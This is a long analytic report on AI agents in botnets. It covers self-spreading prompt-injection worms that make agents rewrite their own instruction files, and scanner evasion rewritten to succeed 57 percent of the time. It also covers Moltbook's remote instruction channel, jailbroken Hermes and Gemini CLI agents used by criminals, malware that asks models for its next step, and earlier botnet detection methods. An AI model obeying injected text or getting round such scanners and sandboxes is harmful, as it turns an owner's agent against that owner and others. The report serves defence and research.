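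As one defense, the researchers tested the strongest written warning they found in public OpenClaw templates, which told the agent never to change its own files at an outsider's request. It cut the attack's success rate on four models from 65 to 37 percent. Restricting shell commands stopped all the harmful tasks, but the agents saved the text and passed it on almost as often as before. Zhang and colleagues call such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it could become harmful later if its permissions changed or the text used a tool the agent was still allowed to use.

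Running the agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely. The agent could change only a temporary copy of its instruction file, which disappeared at the end of the session. The team ran far fewer trials of this defense, but that matters little because the result depends on how the sandbox works rather than on the model's judgment.

Few owners seem to use OpenClaw's sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox turned on. Many of the files were templates or old backups, and people who publish their configurations may not be typical, so some owners probably do use it. The default setting matters more than the survey because most people never change a default. Zhang and colleagues want OpenClaw to ship with the sandbox turned on.

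The worm also worked on Hermes Agent after some changes. Hermes scans new skills for dangerous commands, and the scanner blocked the original versions every time. The researchers rewrote them to get past it and succeeded in 57 percent of 60 trials.

#### How far could it spread?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the worm would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each infected agent met five others per round. At a success rate of 40 percent, each infected agent would infect two of the five on average, and at 84 percent about four. If owners cleaned up 5 percent of the infected agents each round, the infected share would level off at 95 percent or more. If they cleaned up half, it would level off between 37 and 58 percent.

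The result depends heavily on the number of meetings. With one meeting per round and half the infected agents cleaned up, the worm dies out. An agent that talks only to its owner may never meet another agent, so the estimate fits settings where agents routinely share chat rooms.

Messages in the experiment also reached the agents through OpenClaw's command line, which apparently bypassed the pairing and allowlist checks. On a real installation, those checks would block direct messages from an unknown agent, but not a worm in an open group chat or on a web page.

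### Worms that cross between platforms

People use several kinds of agent, often in the same Slack or Telegram channel. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) showed a worm moving between different kinds of agent. Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent programs, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. They also left out the worm's text.

Zha and Wang's worm targeted files that an agent reads on a schedule, such as a heartbeat checklist. Models followed hostile text in those files more often than in their background instructions. The researchers attribute this partly to the text arriving as a user's message. The infection began with one message from an ordinary chat account. The first agent saved the text in its own words, loaded it at the next heartbeat, and then posted a message that infected another agent. The worm reached three agents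 in a row within each program, and three in a chain that crossed from one program to another, without any person sending anything after the first message.

An agent with few permissions could also infect one that could run commands, and the second agent then used its wider permissions for the attacker. An owner who gives an agent in a public channel very little power can therefore still be at risk if that agent shares a room with a more powerful one.

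Zha and Wang tested only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both already old. Both models obeyed 100 percent of the time, but Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials. The study shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work today.

Ordinary permissions didn't solve the problem. Turning off messaging kept the worm from spreading but left it on the machine, while turning off file writing kept it from persisting but still let it spread. Turning off both stopped the worm but left an agent that could do very little.

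Zha and Wang therefore designed a defense, RTW-A, around the order of events. A worm has to save hostile text, get the agent to read it again later, and then make the agent do something risky, such as run a command or send a message. The program that runs the agent breaks the sequence at different points:

- It never lets the agent change the files that define its identity and rules. An administrator updates those separately.
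- It labels files that contain outside text, or that the agent wrote after reading outside text. It refuses to show a labeled file to the model while the agent is able to take risky actions.
- It keeps new memories in a waiting area and admits only entries in a fixed format, which excludes free-form instructions.
- After the agent reads an email or a web page, it lets the agent summarize or analyze the text but blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

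Zha and Wang prove that no attacker's text can complete the sequence if the program checks every read and every risky action, the labels survive restarts, and the model can't remove them. The proof is short because the rules more or less forbid the sequence directly. Making the checks complete is difficult because an agent with an unrestricted shell can open a labeled file with a command, and Zha and Wang acknowledge that such systems would need help from the operating system. They tested RTW-A on one of the three programs, where it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, but they have not published how much it slows the agent down.

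These rules would also make the agent less convenient for its owner. An assistant that answers email reads outside text all day, so it would need approval for nearly every reply. The owner may accept that from an agent that can also run commands on their computer, but find it irritating from one that only schedules meetings.

### Moltbook

Many agent owners set up something close to a command channel themselves. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post and people mostly watch, opened on January 28, 2026. To join, an agent installed a skill. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the skill added a task to the agent's heartbeat, which told the agent to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook's website and follow them once four hours had passed since its last visit.

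This is a pulled command channel, like that of the web-based bots Provos described in 2007, even though Moltbook's purpose is honest. Anyone who controlled the page, including a future owner of the site or an intruder, could have given new instructions to every agent that fetched it. Willison hoped that neither would gain control.

Phones and browsers also fetch updates from one company at intervals, but they normally check the company's signature before installing anything, as Conficker's bots did with their operators' updates. The Moltbook task had agents follow any instructions on the page, so they relied on the address alone, like the bots in the Torpig botnet. Each owner had agreed to the arrangement and could cancel it, so it is legal and much easier to stop than a botnet, but it is no safer if somebody takes over the page.

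Agents also read the forum's posts, so ordinary participants could try to influence them. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning that people could try to steer the agents through it without proving who they were. Security researchers at Zenity Labs tried this on real agents. Their *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that posts prompted more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries to contact the researchers' server in less than a week.

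This is the closest anyone has come to showing the attack at scale on strangers' agents. But the researchers only asked agents to make a harmless request, and an agent that opens a link may still refuse to hand over files. They also counted endpoints, which may not exactly match the number of agents, just as counting internet addresses greatly overstated the size of Torpig.

Moltbook's poor security increased the risk. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a badly configured database that let outsiders read and change all the platform's data, including private messages, 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in. According to Neowin, anyone with an agent's token could impersonate it, and Wiz could still alter existing posts after a first repair. An attacker could have added hostile text to a popular post and waited for agents to read it. The tokens gave access only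 to Moltbook accounts, not to the owners' computers, so an attacker would still have had to persuade each agent to do something harmful.

Wiz also found only 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents each. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the platform could not distinguish an AI agent from a person with a script. A botnet built through Moltbook would therefore have been much smaller than the membership figures suggested.

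### Reasons for doubt

| Demonstration | Steps it covered | Whose agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm | Entry, persistence, repeated orders, spread | The researchers' own, on one computer |
| Zha and Wang's worm | Entry, persistence, spread | The researchers' own |
| ZombAI | Entry, persistence, repeated orders | A proof of concept on ChatGPT |
| Invented project names | Entry | The researchers' own |
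| Unregistered names in llms.txt files | Entry | Strangers' |
| Zenity Labs' test on Moltbook | Entry, through a channel that owners had set up | Strangers' |

The demonstrations that covered the most steps used the most artificial settings. AgentWorm's imitation chat included no people who might question one agent telling another to edit its instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly and succeed less often, because human conversation would dilute the hostile text and some owners would have stricter settings.

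Models also refuse some orders. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm's text in 65 percent of trials but carried out the harmful task in only 48 percent. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex sometimes read a skill's code first and declined to run it, so the attack gave the researchers a remote shell in only 4 of 10 runs. A bot on IRC carries out a valid order every time. An agent that independently obeyed each order 90 percent of the time would carry out ten in a row only about 35 percent of the time. This would be a serious problem for someone spying on one person, because the spy needs that particular agent to keep working. It would matter much less in a flooding attack, where the operator can do without a tenth of the machines.

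Text changes as it passes from agent to agent because each model rewords it. In AgentWorm's chat route, a coordinator's directive might arrive as a suggestion from a peer. Zha and Wang used other models to search for wording that would survive summarizing, and report that it helped, but give no figures. An attacker can avoid the problem by having every agent fetch the same web page or skill. This makes the worm more reliable, but it loses the main advantage of spreading without a central server, because a hosting company or marketplace can remove the single address it depends on.

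Patches are another obstacle, though not equally for every product. OpenAI's fixes to ChatGPT reach everyone who uses it, but OpenClaw runs on its owners' computers, and each owner has to install the update. Some weaknesses may also remain because the developers don't regard them as flaws. OpenClaw's developers closed the report by Spira and colleagues, reasoning that an owner who installs a skill has chosen to trust it.

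None of this makes such a botnet impossible. The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may be better at recognizing hostile text. Newer models are also more capable, so an attacker would gain more from taking over an agent that runs on one.

For now, attackers have an easier option: using their own agents. In July, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* on a man who told Google's coding agent that he was an authorized security tester and used it to build a botnet. He did not take the agent from another owner.

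A case from October comes closer to hijacking. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attacker's agent that looked for AI models left open to the internet and used them for its own reasoning. The victims paid for the computing power, and the attacker didn't need an account that an AI company could ban. Symantec used a decoy to capture the agent's instructions, which allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools, including some for managing botnets. The decoy didn't run those tools, so the instructions show what the attacker intended, not how well it worked. The attacker had taken over the model owners' computing power but was not commanding any agents they may have had.

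An attacker who can already run programs on a machine has little reason to persuade the owner's agent to cooperate. They can install another agent, choose its model and instructions, and put their own account on its allowlist, as happened in the Carbonato case.

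## What happened when attackers installed agents and commanded them through Telegram?

Carbonato is a botnet whose operators install Hermes Agent on the servers they break into and send it tasks over Telegram. *CARBONATO*, published by the security company ThreatDown on September 22, 2026, describes how the company's researchers found the botnet through a server the operators had left open. The operators use the same agent program that ordinary owners do and replaced only its instructions.

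### The open archive

Docker is a program that runs software in containers, closed-off environments that each hold an application and the files it needs. A container starts from a stored copy called an image, and a registry is a server that holds images. In August 2026, ThreatDown found a registry that anyone could access without a password. Internet scanning services had listed it since May. Over a day, the researchers downloaded 59 repositories (sets of related images) and 4.3 gigabytes of data, without changing anything on the server.

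The images dated from October 2024 to August 2026 and came from two lines of business, distributing cryptocurrency wallet apps with hidden malware and running the botnet.

An archive of tools is good evidence of how an operation works, but it reveals little about how far the operation got. Neither Antipov (2026), in *Carbonato захватывает Docker-серверы через Telegram. Для взлома даже не нужны уязвимости*, nor The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) gives the number of infected servers, names a victim or reports how many passwords and keys the operators stole. Carbonato could have a dozen bots or thousands. Antipov reports that six of the seven registries ThreatDown knew about were still online on September 3, so the operation outlasted its discovery at least briefly.

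Several clues point to Costa Rica: the time zone in some configuration files, a Telegram name that includes the country's dialing code, and the location of the network that infected servers connect back to. ThreatDown doesn't consider any one of them enough to identify the operators, and the time zone and Telegram name would be easy to fake.

### Entry and spread

Carbonato can take over a server without exploiting a flaw in Docker if an administrator has let Docker's background program accept requests over the network, through port 2375, without a password. That program starts and stops containers, so anyone who can reach the port can start one with access to the server's whole disk, which amounts to full control of the server.

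Docker keeps the port closed by default and warns against opening it this way. According to 林 (2026) in *Carbonato 殭屍網路部署 AI 代理 滲透遭駭 Docker 主機*, a Docker spokesperson said the option remains because some customers have legitimate uses for it. The spokesperson also said developers had sent the company no security reports about the port since the risk was first documented in 2013.

Once inside, Carbonato runs a script that opens a connection from the server to a machine in Costa Rica. The operators can log in through this connection, even if a firewall blocks incoming connections. The script also installs the operators' login key and announces the new server in Telegram. It disguises the container as a standard part of Linux, sets the malware to restart after a reboot, and locks its files against changes.

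Every five minutes, each infected server scans its connected networks for other open Docker ports and repeats the process on any it finds. Ordinary scripts do all of this without the AI agent. Carbonato would still be a working worm that gave its operators remote access if Hermes were removed. The break-in is the same on every server, so using a model for it would only make it slower and more expensive.

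### One order through Carbonato

The operators installed Hermes without changing its code, then overwrote its persona file, SOUL.md. The new 39-line file makes the agent a hacker called GH0ST and instructs it to keep its access to the server, do whatever the operators ask, and collect credentials. A virus scanner would find only a legitimate program with an unusual text file. For that reason, ThreatDown advises against blocking Hermes itself.

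Suppose an operator wants to know whether a newly infected server holds any database passwords. Based on the accounts by Antipov and The Hacker News, the order would go like this:

1. The operator writes the request in a Telegram chat, in ordinary language.
2. Hermes, running on the infected server, receives the message and sends it, along with the persona, to a model relay. This is a server of the operators' own that passes requests to a language model.
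3. The model writes a terminal command, perhaps one that lists the programs installed on the server.
4. Hermes runs the command and returns the output to the model.
5. The model reads the output and writes the next command, for example to open the settings of a database program it has noticed. The two repeat this until the model considers the task finished.
6. Hermes posts a report in the Telegram chat.

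The phone bill in freeCodeCamp's example went through almost the same steps. But neither account of Carbonato includes a real order or an agent's reply, so it is unclear how well the operators' version works in practice.

### Plain language against a fixed command list

Darktrace describes an earlier botnet, OracleIV, whose orders always consist of a type of attack, a target, a duration, a rate and a port. As with the IRC bots that Provos tracked, making OracleIV do anything else requires a new program.

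Carbonato's operators can tell the agent what they want without specifying how to get it. This is most useful for tasks that differ from one machine to the next, such as finding a server's passwords, which may be in a settings file, a backup or a script that an administrator forgot about. A fixed search command covers only the places its author thought of, while a model can check what is installed and choose where to search based on that.

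Each order to an agent takes more computation, however. Sending a line to every bot in an IRC channel takes almost none. If an order takes an agent ten requests to the model, the same order on 1,000 servers takes 10,000 requests, and each request takes time and includes the persona and the conversation so far. Agents are therefore poorly suited to flooding a website, which requires thousands of machines to do one simple thing at once, and much better suited to searching a few valuable servers.

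Bots and agents also go wrong in different ways. A bot follows a valid order exactly, even if the order is a mistake, while an agent given a vague order guesses what the operator meant. An agent can also read an error message and try something else, where a bot would fail. But the model writes the agent's final report itself, and may describe a failed search as successful.

Unlike an IRC bot, which contains everything it needs to carry out an order, Hermes needs a model to interpret one. The model's provider could refuse the requests or close the account. The relay presumably helps, because the operators can switch models in one place and don't have to leave a provider's key on every infected server. If they lost the model altogether, they could still use their remote login to type commands themselves.

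Each server infected with Carbonato probably contains a Telegram bot token, which may let an investigator read the operators' messages, as with the older TeleRAT. HEAVYGRAM's state-backed operators evidently also decided that Telegram's convenience outweighed this risk.

### Where the AI runs

Security companies described three other setups in 2026. Unit 42 found an attacker who controlled Hermes over Telegram from his own server. A man known as bandcampro used Google's coding agent to manage ordinary bots. Cisco's Talos research group examined CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that queries several models for its next step.

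| | Where the AI agent or model runs | Who chooses the next step | What runs on victims' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbonato | Agent on each infected server, model reached through a relay | The model, after the operator sets a task | Hermes Agent and ordinary scripts |
| Unit 42's case | Agent on the attacker's server, model at DeepSeek | The model, after the attacker sets a task | Nothing, since the agent's attacks failed |
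| bandcampro | Agent on the operator's side, model at Google | The operator, with many suggestions from the agent | A simple script that fetches commands |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Models at up to four AI companies | The models, by vote | A program with a fixed menu of actions, though Talos has confirmed no victims |

### The campaign steered through Hermes

Unit 42 published its report on July 30, 2026. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai using the names knaithe and KnYuan, had connected Hermes to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gave it tasks over Telegram. The agent attacked other machines from the attacker's own server. In that sense it was an ordinary agent that its owner used for crime, rather than a bot on a compromised computer like Carbonato's.

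Unit 42 reconstructed one session, from May 7, in detail. The only instruction it recovered from the attacker was a task at the beginning. The agent first tried a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of which ran a vulnerable version, but the attack needed a setting this installation didn't have. The agent judged Langflow a dead end and looked for a better target without being told to.

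The agent compared how widely people used ten kinds of software and searched GitHub for popular attack programs. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office work, partly because the attack program for n8n had 258 stars on GitHub. A search engine for internet-connected machines listed 25,209 n8n installations in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them, probed roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions.

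The agent noticed only then that the attack required a form where anyone could upload a file without logging in. One of the three installations had forms, but they required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 others, found no public forms, and got into none of them.

The attacker did much better when he worked by hand with conventional tools. In separate attacks, he took data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix networking equipment and ran commands on 11 servers that used Marimo, a programming tool.

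Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable, but this seems generous. The agent chose its target partly by the popularity of an attack program and read the program's requirements properly only after it had started. An experienced attacker would probably have checked them first. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, but a person with a simple script could also check the versions of 40 servers quickly. It was more impressive that the agent gave up on one approach and found another by itself.

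The agent also exposed the attacker's files when, in response to a Telegram message, it started a file server in his home folder instead of a separate one. Anyone on the internet could then read his AI keys, attack programs, target lists and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the team could read the attacker's configuration files and the instructions he had sent to the models. The attacker had been careful in other respects, emptying folders after use and turning off one tool's logs. Unit 42 doesn't quote the Telegram message, so it is hard to tell whether he asked for too much or the agent chose the wrong folder.

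The attacker had also tested American tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, through a service that hid where his requests came from. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests and that it had already disabled an account it linked to the campaign. He had set up several Chinese models too, so losing one provider would not have stopped him.

Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) reported a similar case the same month in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. They found the logs of a Hermes agent that an attacker had set to run commands without asking for approval. The agent looked for ways to gain administrator rights on the ministry's machines and listed the contents of a folder that included personnel records going back to 2012. Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that the files left the network and could not determine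 how the attacker got in. The attacker also had Hades, conventional malware with its own command servers, so the agent was an addition to older methods of keeping access, as with Carbonato.

### An AI agent managing eight ordinary bots

Bandcampro, the man Fadilpašić described, used Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to build a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyzes 200 logs of his sessions with the agent from March 19 to April 21, 2026.

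Each bot was a short script, with no AI, that contacted a web server every five seconds and ran any command waiting there, much like the web-based bots of 2007. The operator controlled the bots through Gemini CLI. He asked in Russian which machines were online or what files the doctor's computer contained, and Gemini CLI turned the question into a command, sent it through the server and explained the result.

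This arrangement has fewer drawbacks than Carbonato's. One agent can serve any number of bots, and the bots never contact an AI company, so their traffic doesn't reveal that a model is involved. If Google had closed the account, the bots would have kept running and waited for commands, though the operator might have struggled to write the commands himself.

TrendAI's title refers to March 23, when the operator moved the botnet to a new server after firewalls and antivirus programs had begun to block its connections. Between 12:42 and 12:48, Gemini CLI followed a guide it had helped to prepare, set up the server and fixed several connection errors. But when the operator came back from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no bots had connected. At 15:12 it worked out that the old server was still receiving some of their traffic, and at 15:22, after the operator had shut that server down,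 it confirmed that all the bots were back. TrendAI's count of ten minutes of debugging covers only this last stage. The whole move took two hours and forty minutes, including the break.

That is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging. He also saved the procedure in three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes. TrendAI argues that another criminal could give the files to a different agent and have a similar botnet running in minutes, which would make taking down a server less useful. The logs don't show anyone else doing this.

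According to TrendAI, the agent produced 89 percent of the text in the logs. Text volume is a poor measure of the agent's share of the work, because models write long answers to short questions. The operator chose the victims and decided what to do with them.

Gemini CLI refused some of the attacker's requests, including one for a tool that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, even though he described his work as testing. According to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026), he dropped requests when he couldn't get around a refusal. Sometimes the agent declined a task but suggested how he could do it by hand. It also lost track of an attempt to get into a company's network after the conversation grew too long.

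### Malware that asks models for its orders

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Once installed, it queries up to four models, from DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google, to decide what to do next. It needs no messages from a person and no command server run by the attacker.

According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), the models choose from a short menu of actions that includes stealing data, hiding malicious code inside another program, and making sure the malware survives a restart. The program queries the models one at a time and takes the action with the most votes. DeepSeek's choice breaks ties. If one model refuses or doesn't respond, the others' votes can still determine the action. If all of them fail, the program waits and tries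 again.

CLOSEDQUORUM has a command list, like an IRC bot, but a model picks from it instead of a person. In a way, this is the reverse of Carbonato, where a person still gave the orders but without a command list. The short list limits how badly the model can go wrong, since it can't invent an action the program doesn't recognize, but it also limits what the program can do. One command, "move", had no code behind it in the copy that Talos examined.

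Talos has not confirmed that anyone used CLOSEDQUORUM against a victim. The public copy contained placeholders instead of keys to the AI services, so Talos worked out the decision process from the code and never saw all of it run. Traces in the program linked its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, calls CLOSEDQUORUM evidence of an architecture, not of an active campaign.

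It is also unclear what the models' voting achieves. A program that always stole data first and then arranged to survive a restart would need no models, so it would cost nothing to run and no model could refuse to help. Models would be useful if the best order of steps varied a lot between computers, but nobody has shown that it does for a password stealer.

A related tool has apparently gone further. In October, Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* that Talos had seen a new command framework with built-in AI in use.

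### Did agents make up for a lack of skill?

The best evidence that attackers did this comes from November. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarizes research by the security company SOCRadar on a French speaker it calls BabidiGhost. He used a version of Hermes set up not to refuse requests, and had trouble even finding the files it produced. In nine days he attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland, and stole an insurer's customer database and 8.6 gigabytes of files from local governments.

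He still typed 1,801 orders, about 200 a day, or roughly 36 per target if there were 50. The insurer was running software with a flaw known since 2023, and programs to exploit it were easy to find. The agent supplied the skill to find and use those programs, but installing the update would have protected the insurer from this attack. Unskilled attackers could get help long before AI, for instance by buying a ready-made bot such as Agobot. An agent goes further because it can explain what went wrong and try again.

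Carbonato is weaker evidence on this point. Its archive begins in October 2024, but Hermes didn't come out until February 2026, so at least part of the operation predates the agent. The operators could already write or obtain a worm, and they used AI for work a skilled person could have done through the same remote login. Unit 42's attacker was more successful without his agent than with it.

The way researchers find these cases also makes attackers look less skilled than they may be as a group. ThreatDown, Unit 42, Hunt.io and SOCRadar all worked from servers that attackers had left open to the internet. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) draws on prompts that Talos collected from attackers' computers. An operator who secures their servers and computers is much less likely to appear in these reports. Agents may make exposure more common, as in Unit 42's case, but researchers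 have no sample of careful operators for comparison.

To measure exposure more widely, Hunt.io and Diachenko searched the open internet for Hermes control panels, which returned about 5,900 events in a month, and for folders of Hermes results, which returned 575 entries. Neither figure is a count of criminals, because one panel can produce several events and honest owners also leave panels open.

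All of these companies also sell security products, so they stand to gain from alarm about new threats. That is a reason to be wary of their forecasts, such as TrendAI's expectation that botnets like bandcampro's will spread. Their accounts of single cases are more reliable because they come from the attackers' own logs and files. In November, Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reported on further campaigns and found that the agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces, which might help investigators catch more careful operators in future.

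### Why attackers want AI keys

Carbonato's persona file ranks keys to AI services above remote logins, access tokens and databases. An AI key is a secret string that lets a program use a company's models, and the account holder is billed for the use. A stolen key is attractive to someone who runs agents because every order costs money, which the thief can avoid paying. The requests also appear to come from a legitimate customer, at least until the provider examines their contents more closely.

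The persona file shows only what the operators wanted. Neither Antipov nor The Hacker News reports that the operators ran Carbonato's own agents on stolen keys. They might equally have planned to sell the keys.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that companies use to route requests to various AI models. The attackers stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A LiteLLM server can be worth more to attackers than an employee's computer because it may hold keys to several AI companies' services.

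In the IRC era, an operator valued a hijacked computer mainly for its internet connection and the personal data on it. But a thief can use a stolen AI key from anywhere, and removing the malware from the server doesn't cancel it. ThreatDown therefore advises owners of affected servers to replace any AI keys stored there and to watch how the keys are used.

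## Can network traffic reveal a machine commanded through chat?

ThreatDown found Carbonato through a server that its operators had left open. The owners of the infected servers would have had to detect it on their own machines or networks. An administrator can usually see that a computer keeps contacting Telegram, but not whether an employee is chatting, a bot is waiting for commands or an agent is running tasks for its owner. Researchers have tried to distinguish bots from people since the IRC era, with some success. Network traffic is much less useful for the newer problem of distinguishing bots from agents that somebody installed on purpose.

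### Reading IRC traffic

The simplest way to detect IRC bots was to watch port 6667, the usual IRC port, for known bot commands. *The Zombie Roundup* (Cooke, Jahanian and McPherson, 2005) argued that this would stop working as operators adapted.

The researchers connected unpatched Windows computers to the internet 12 times, typically for 12 to 72 hours, behind a device that slowed and recorded their traffic. At least three of the botnets that recruited these computers used high-numbered ports, so a monitor on port 6667 would have missed them. The researchers confirmed that all of the bots' outgoing connections carried command traffic, then looked for traits the connections shared, but found no simple ones. Some connections lasted more than nine hours and others less than a second, and the amount of data varied widely, even among IRC connections alone.

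Reaction time was not a reliable sign either. A bot sits idle for long periods and then answers faster than a person could. According to Cooke and colleagues, an earlier system that looked for this pattern found idle IRC connections but raised many false alarms.

One group of researchers concluded that an operator can defeat any detector that depends on command traffic, for instance by encrypting the traffic or adding random noise. They suggested looking first at what bots do to other machines. A monitor would detect a computer scanning or flooding its neighbors, and an investigator would then search that computer for the command channel. An operator who rents out a botnet for attacks can't easily avoid this kind of detection, but it would do little against a spy who only copies documents.

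### Scoring nicknames

Operators adapted slowly enough that reading IRC traffic was still useful two years later. *Rishi* (Goebel and Holz, 2007) describes a program that looked mainly at nicknames. Only one user on an IRC network can have a given nickname at a time, so bots generate theirs by a rule.

Rishi gave a nickname one point for each suspicious piece of text, such as a country code, one for each special character and one for each pair of digits. It added ten points if the nickname matched one of 52 patterns, which Goebel and Holz had derived from more than 4,000 bots, or closely resembled a nickname Rishi had already flagged. A score of at least ten points triggered an alarm. In their example, RBOT|CHN|XP-5678 gets three points for its pieces of text, two for the vertical bars and two for the digits. Its resemblance to RBOT|DEU|XP-1234, which Rishi flagged earlier, raises the score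 from seven to 17.

Goebel and Holz ran Rishi for 14 days at RWTH Aachen University, which had about 30,000 computer users. It found 82 infected machines and wrongly flagged five others. The university also ran Blast-o-Mat, which watched for scanning, spam and attempts to infect decoys, much as Cooke and colleagues had recommended. Blast-o-Mat found 54 infected machines, 34 of which Rishi also found. Rishi therefore missed at least 20 infections and Blast-o-Mat at least 48, and nobody knows how many both missed. Rishi could also detect a bot hours earlier, because a spam bot connects to IRC soon after infection but may wait a long time before sending spam.

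Some of Rishi's alarms came from botnet researchers, whose fake bots used the same kinds of nicknames as real ones. Their traffic passed through a campus server belonging to Tor, a network that hides where connections come from. Rishi had recognized the nicknames correctly, but the programs using them were harmless.

A careful operator could get past Rishi. One bot picked its nickname from a list of 32,398 ordinary-looking names. Another botnet used new names for most of the IRC commands, and Rishi detected it only because the bot's author had left one unchanged. Encryption would have hidden the nicknames.

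### Many machines answering one order

*BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) looked for machines that respond in the same way at about the same time, a sign that is harder to remove. Bots in the same botnet tend to respond to an order like this because they run the same program, while people using the same server rarely act so alike.

BotSniffer groups the computers on a local network by the server they contact. In each time window, it checks how many members of a group are scanning, sending spam or downloading programs. If enough of them are, for example half the group, it counts the activity as a joint reply.

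BotSniffer can also compare the text of IRC messages. It cuts each message into overlapping pairs of characters, then divides twice the number of shared pairs by the total number of pairs in both messages. For example, "done 14" and "done 27" contain six pairs each and share four, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If enough of a group's messages are this similar, BotSniffer also counts them as a joint reply.

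#### The sequential test

One joint reply could be a coincidence, so BotSniffer keeps a running score. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a joint reply in a given window is 0.9 for a botnet and 0.2 for unrelated computers. A joint reply is then 4.5 times as likely from a botnet as from unrelated computers, and BotSniffer adds the natural logarithm of 4.5, about 1.50, to the score. If some computers respond but not jointly, the probabilities are 0.1 for a botnet and 0.8 for unrelated computers, and the score falls by about 2.08.

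The administrator decides how many errors to accept. Gu and colleagues aimed for false alarms on at most 0.5 percent of innocent groups and misses on at most 1 percent of botnets. These targets set two limits:

- BotSniffer raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(0.99/0.005), about 5.29.
- It clears the group when the score falls to ln(0.01/0.995), about −4.60.

BotSniffer needs four joint replies in a row to recognize a botnet, because three add up to only 4.51 and four add up to 6.02. If one window has no joint reply, BotSniffer needs five joint replies and therefore six windows. It clears the group after three windows in a row without a joint reply. With these numbers, BotSniffer takes about four and a half windows on average to recognize a botnet.

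The calculation assumes that each window is independent evidence. Gu and colleagues point out that a single scan order can keep bots busy for a long time, which helps BotSniffer collect replies quickly. But four windows of the same scan are not really independent. A large software update could also keep many uninfected computers downloading from one server for several windows, so the true false alarm rate may be higher than the chosen limit.

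#### Results

BotSniffer raised few false alarms when Gu and colleagues tested it on about 189 days of IRC traffic from their campus. It wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers, or 0.16 percent. All 11 came from an extra test, meant for networks with a single bot, that compares the messages one computer receives from others in its channel. In one case, several people had posted rows of @ signs at about the same time. BotSniffer raised no false alarms on five recordings of all campus traffic, but these lasted only between ten minutes and five hours.

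It also found all eight botnets in the test. Three were recordings of real botnets, and the researchers produced the other five with modified bots or imitations of web-based ones. With so few botnets, the result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 63 percent.

### What encryption and shared platforms removed

Encryption stops a monitor from reading nicknames or comparing the text of messages, but BotSniffer can still detect that many computers have started scanning together. Message lengths also remain visible. In *CoCoSpot*, Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann used sequences of message lengths, among other features, to recognize command channels without reading the messages. This works because many bots send requests and receive answers in fixed forms. Orders to an LLM agent are free text, so their lengths should vary much more.

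To save work, BotSniffer could skip traffic to a list of trusted servers, such as those of Google and Yahoo. Gu and colleagues recognized that an operator might send orders through one of those servers to avoid detection, but said that administrators did not have to use the list.

That would not have helped much, because BotSniffer groups computers by the server they contact. Five bots that took orders from Twitter would be in the same group as every employee who used Twitter. Even if all five began scanning at the same moment, they would make up far less than half the group. If only one computer in the office were infected, there would be no joint replies to detect.

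Encryption generally hides what a connection carries, but an administrator can usually still see which service it connects to and the timing and size of the messages. Someone with access to the computer can also find out which program opened the connection and whether a person was using the computer at the time.

When a web connection repeats at regular intervals, that is good evidence that a program is making it. Many harmless programs do this, so timing alone produces many false alarms. Gu and colleagues tested a method that looked for such connections. In three recordings of normal traffic, lasting between one and three hours, it flagged 52 websites. The causes included Gmail checking for new mail, browser toolbars and a page of live bus times that two computers kept reloading. The method also missed a bot that waited a random time between visits.

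### Whether anyone was at the keyboard

When a person opens Twitter, they usually click a mouse or press a key just before the connection starts. *Towards Detection of Botnet Communication through Social Media by Monitoring User Activity* (Burghouwt, Spruit and Sips, 2011) treats a connection without such an action as suspicious. This method requires no knowledge of the bot and no access to its messages.

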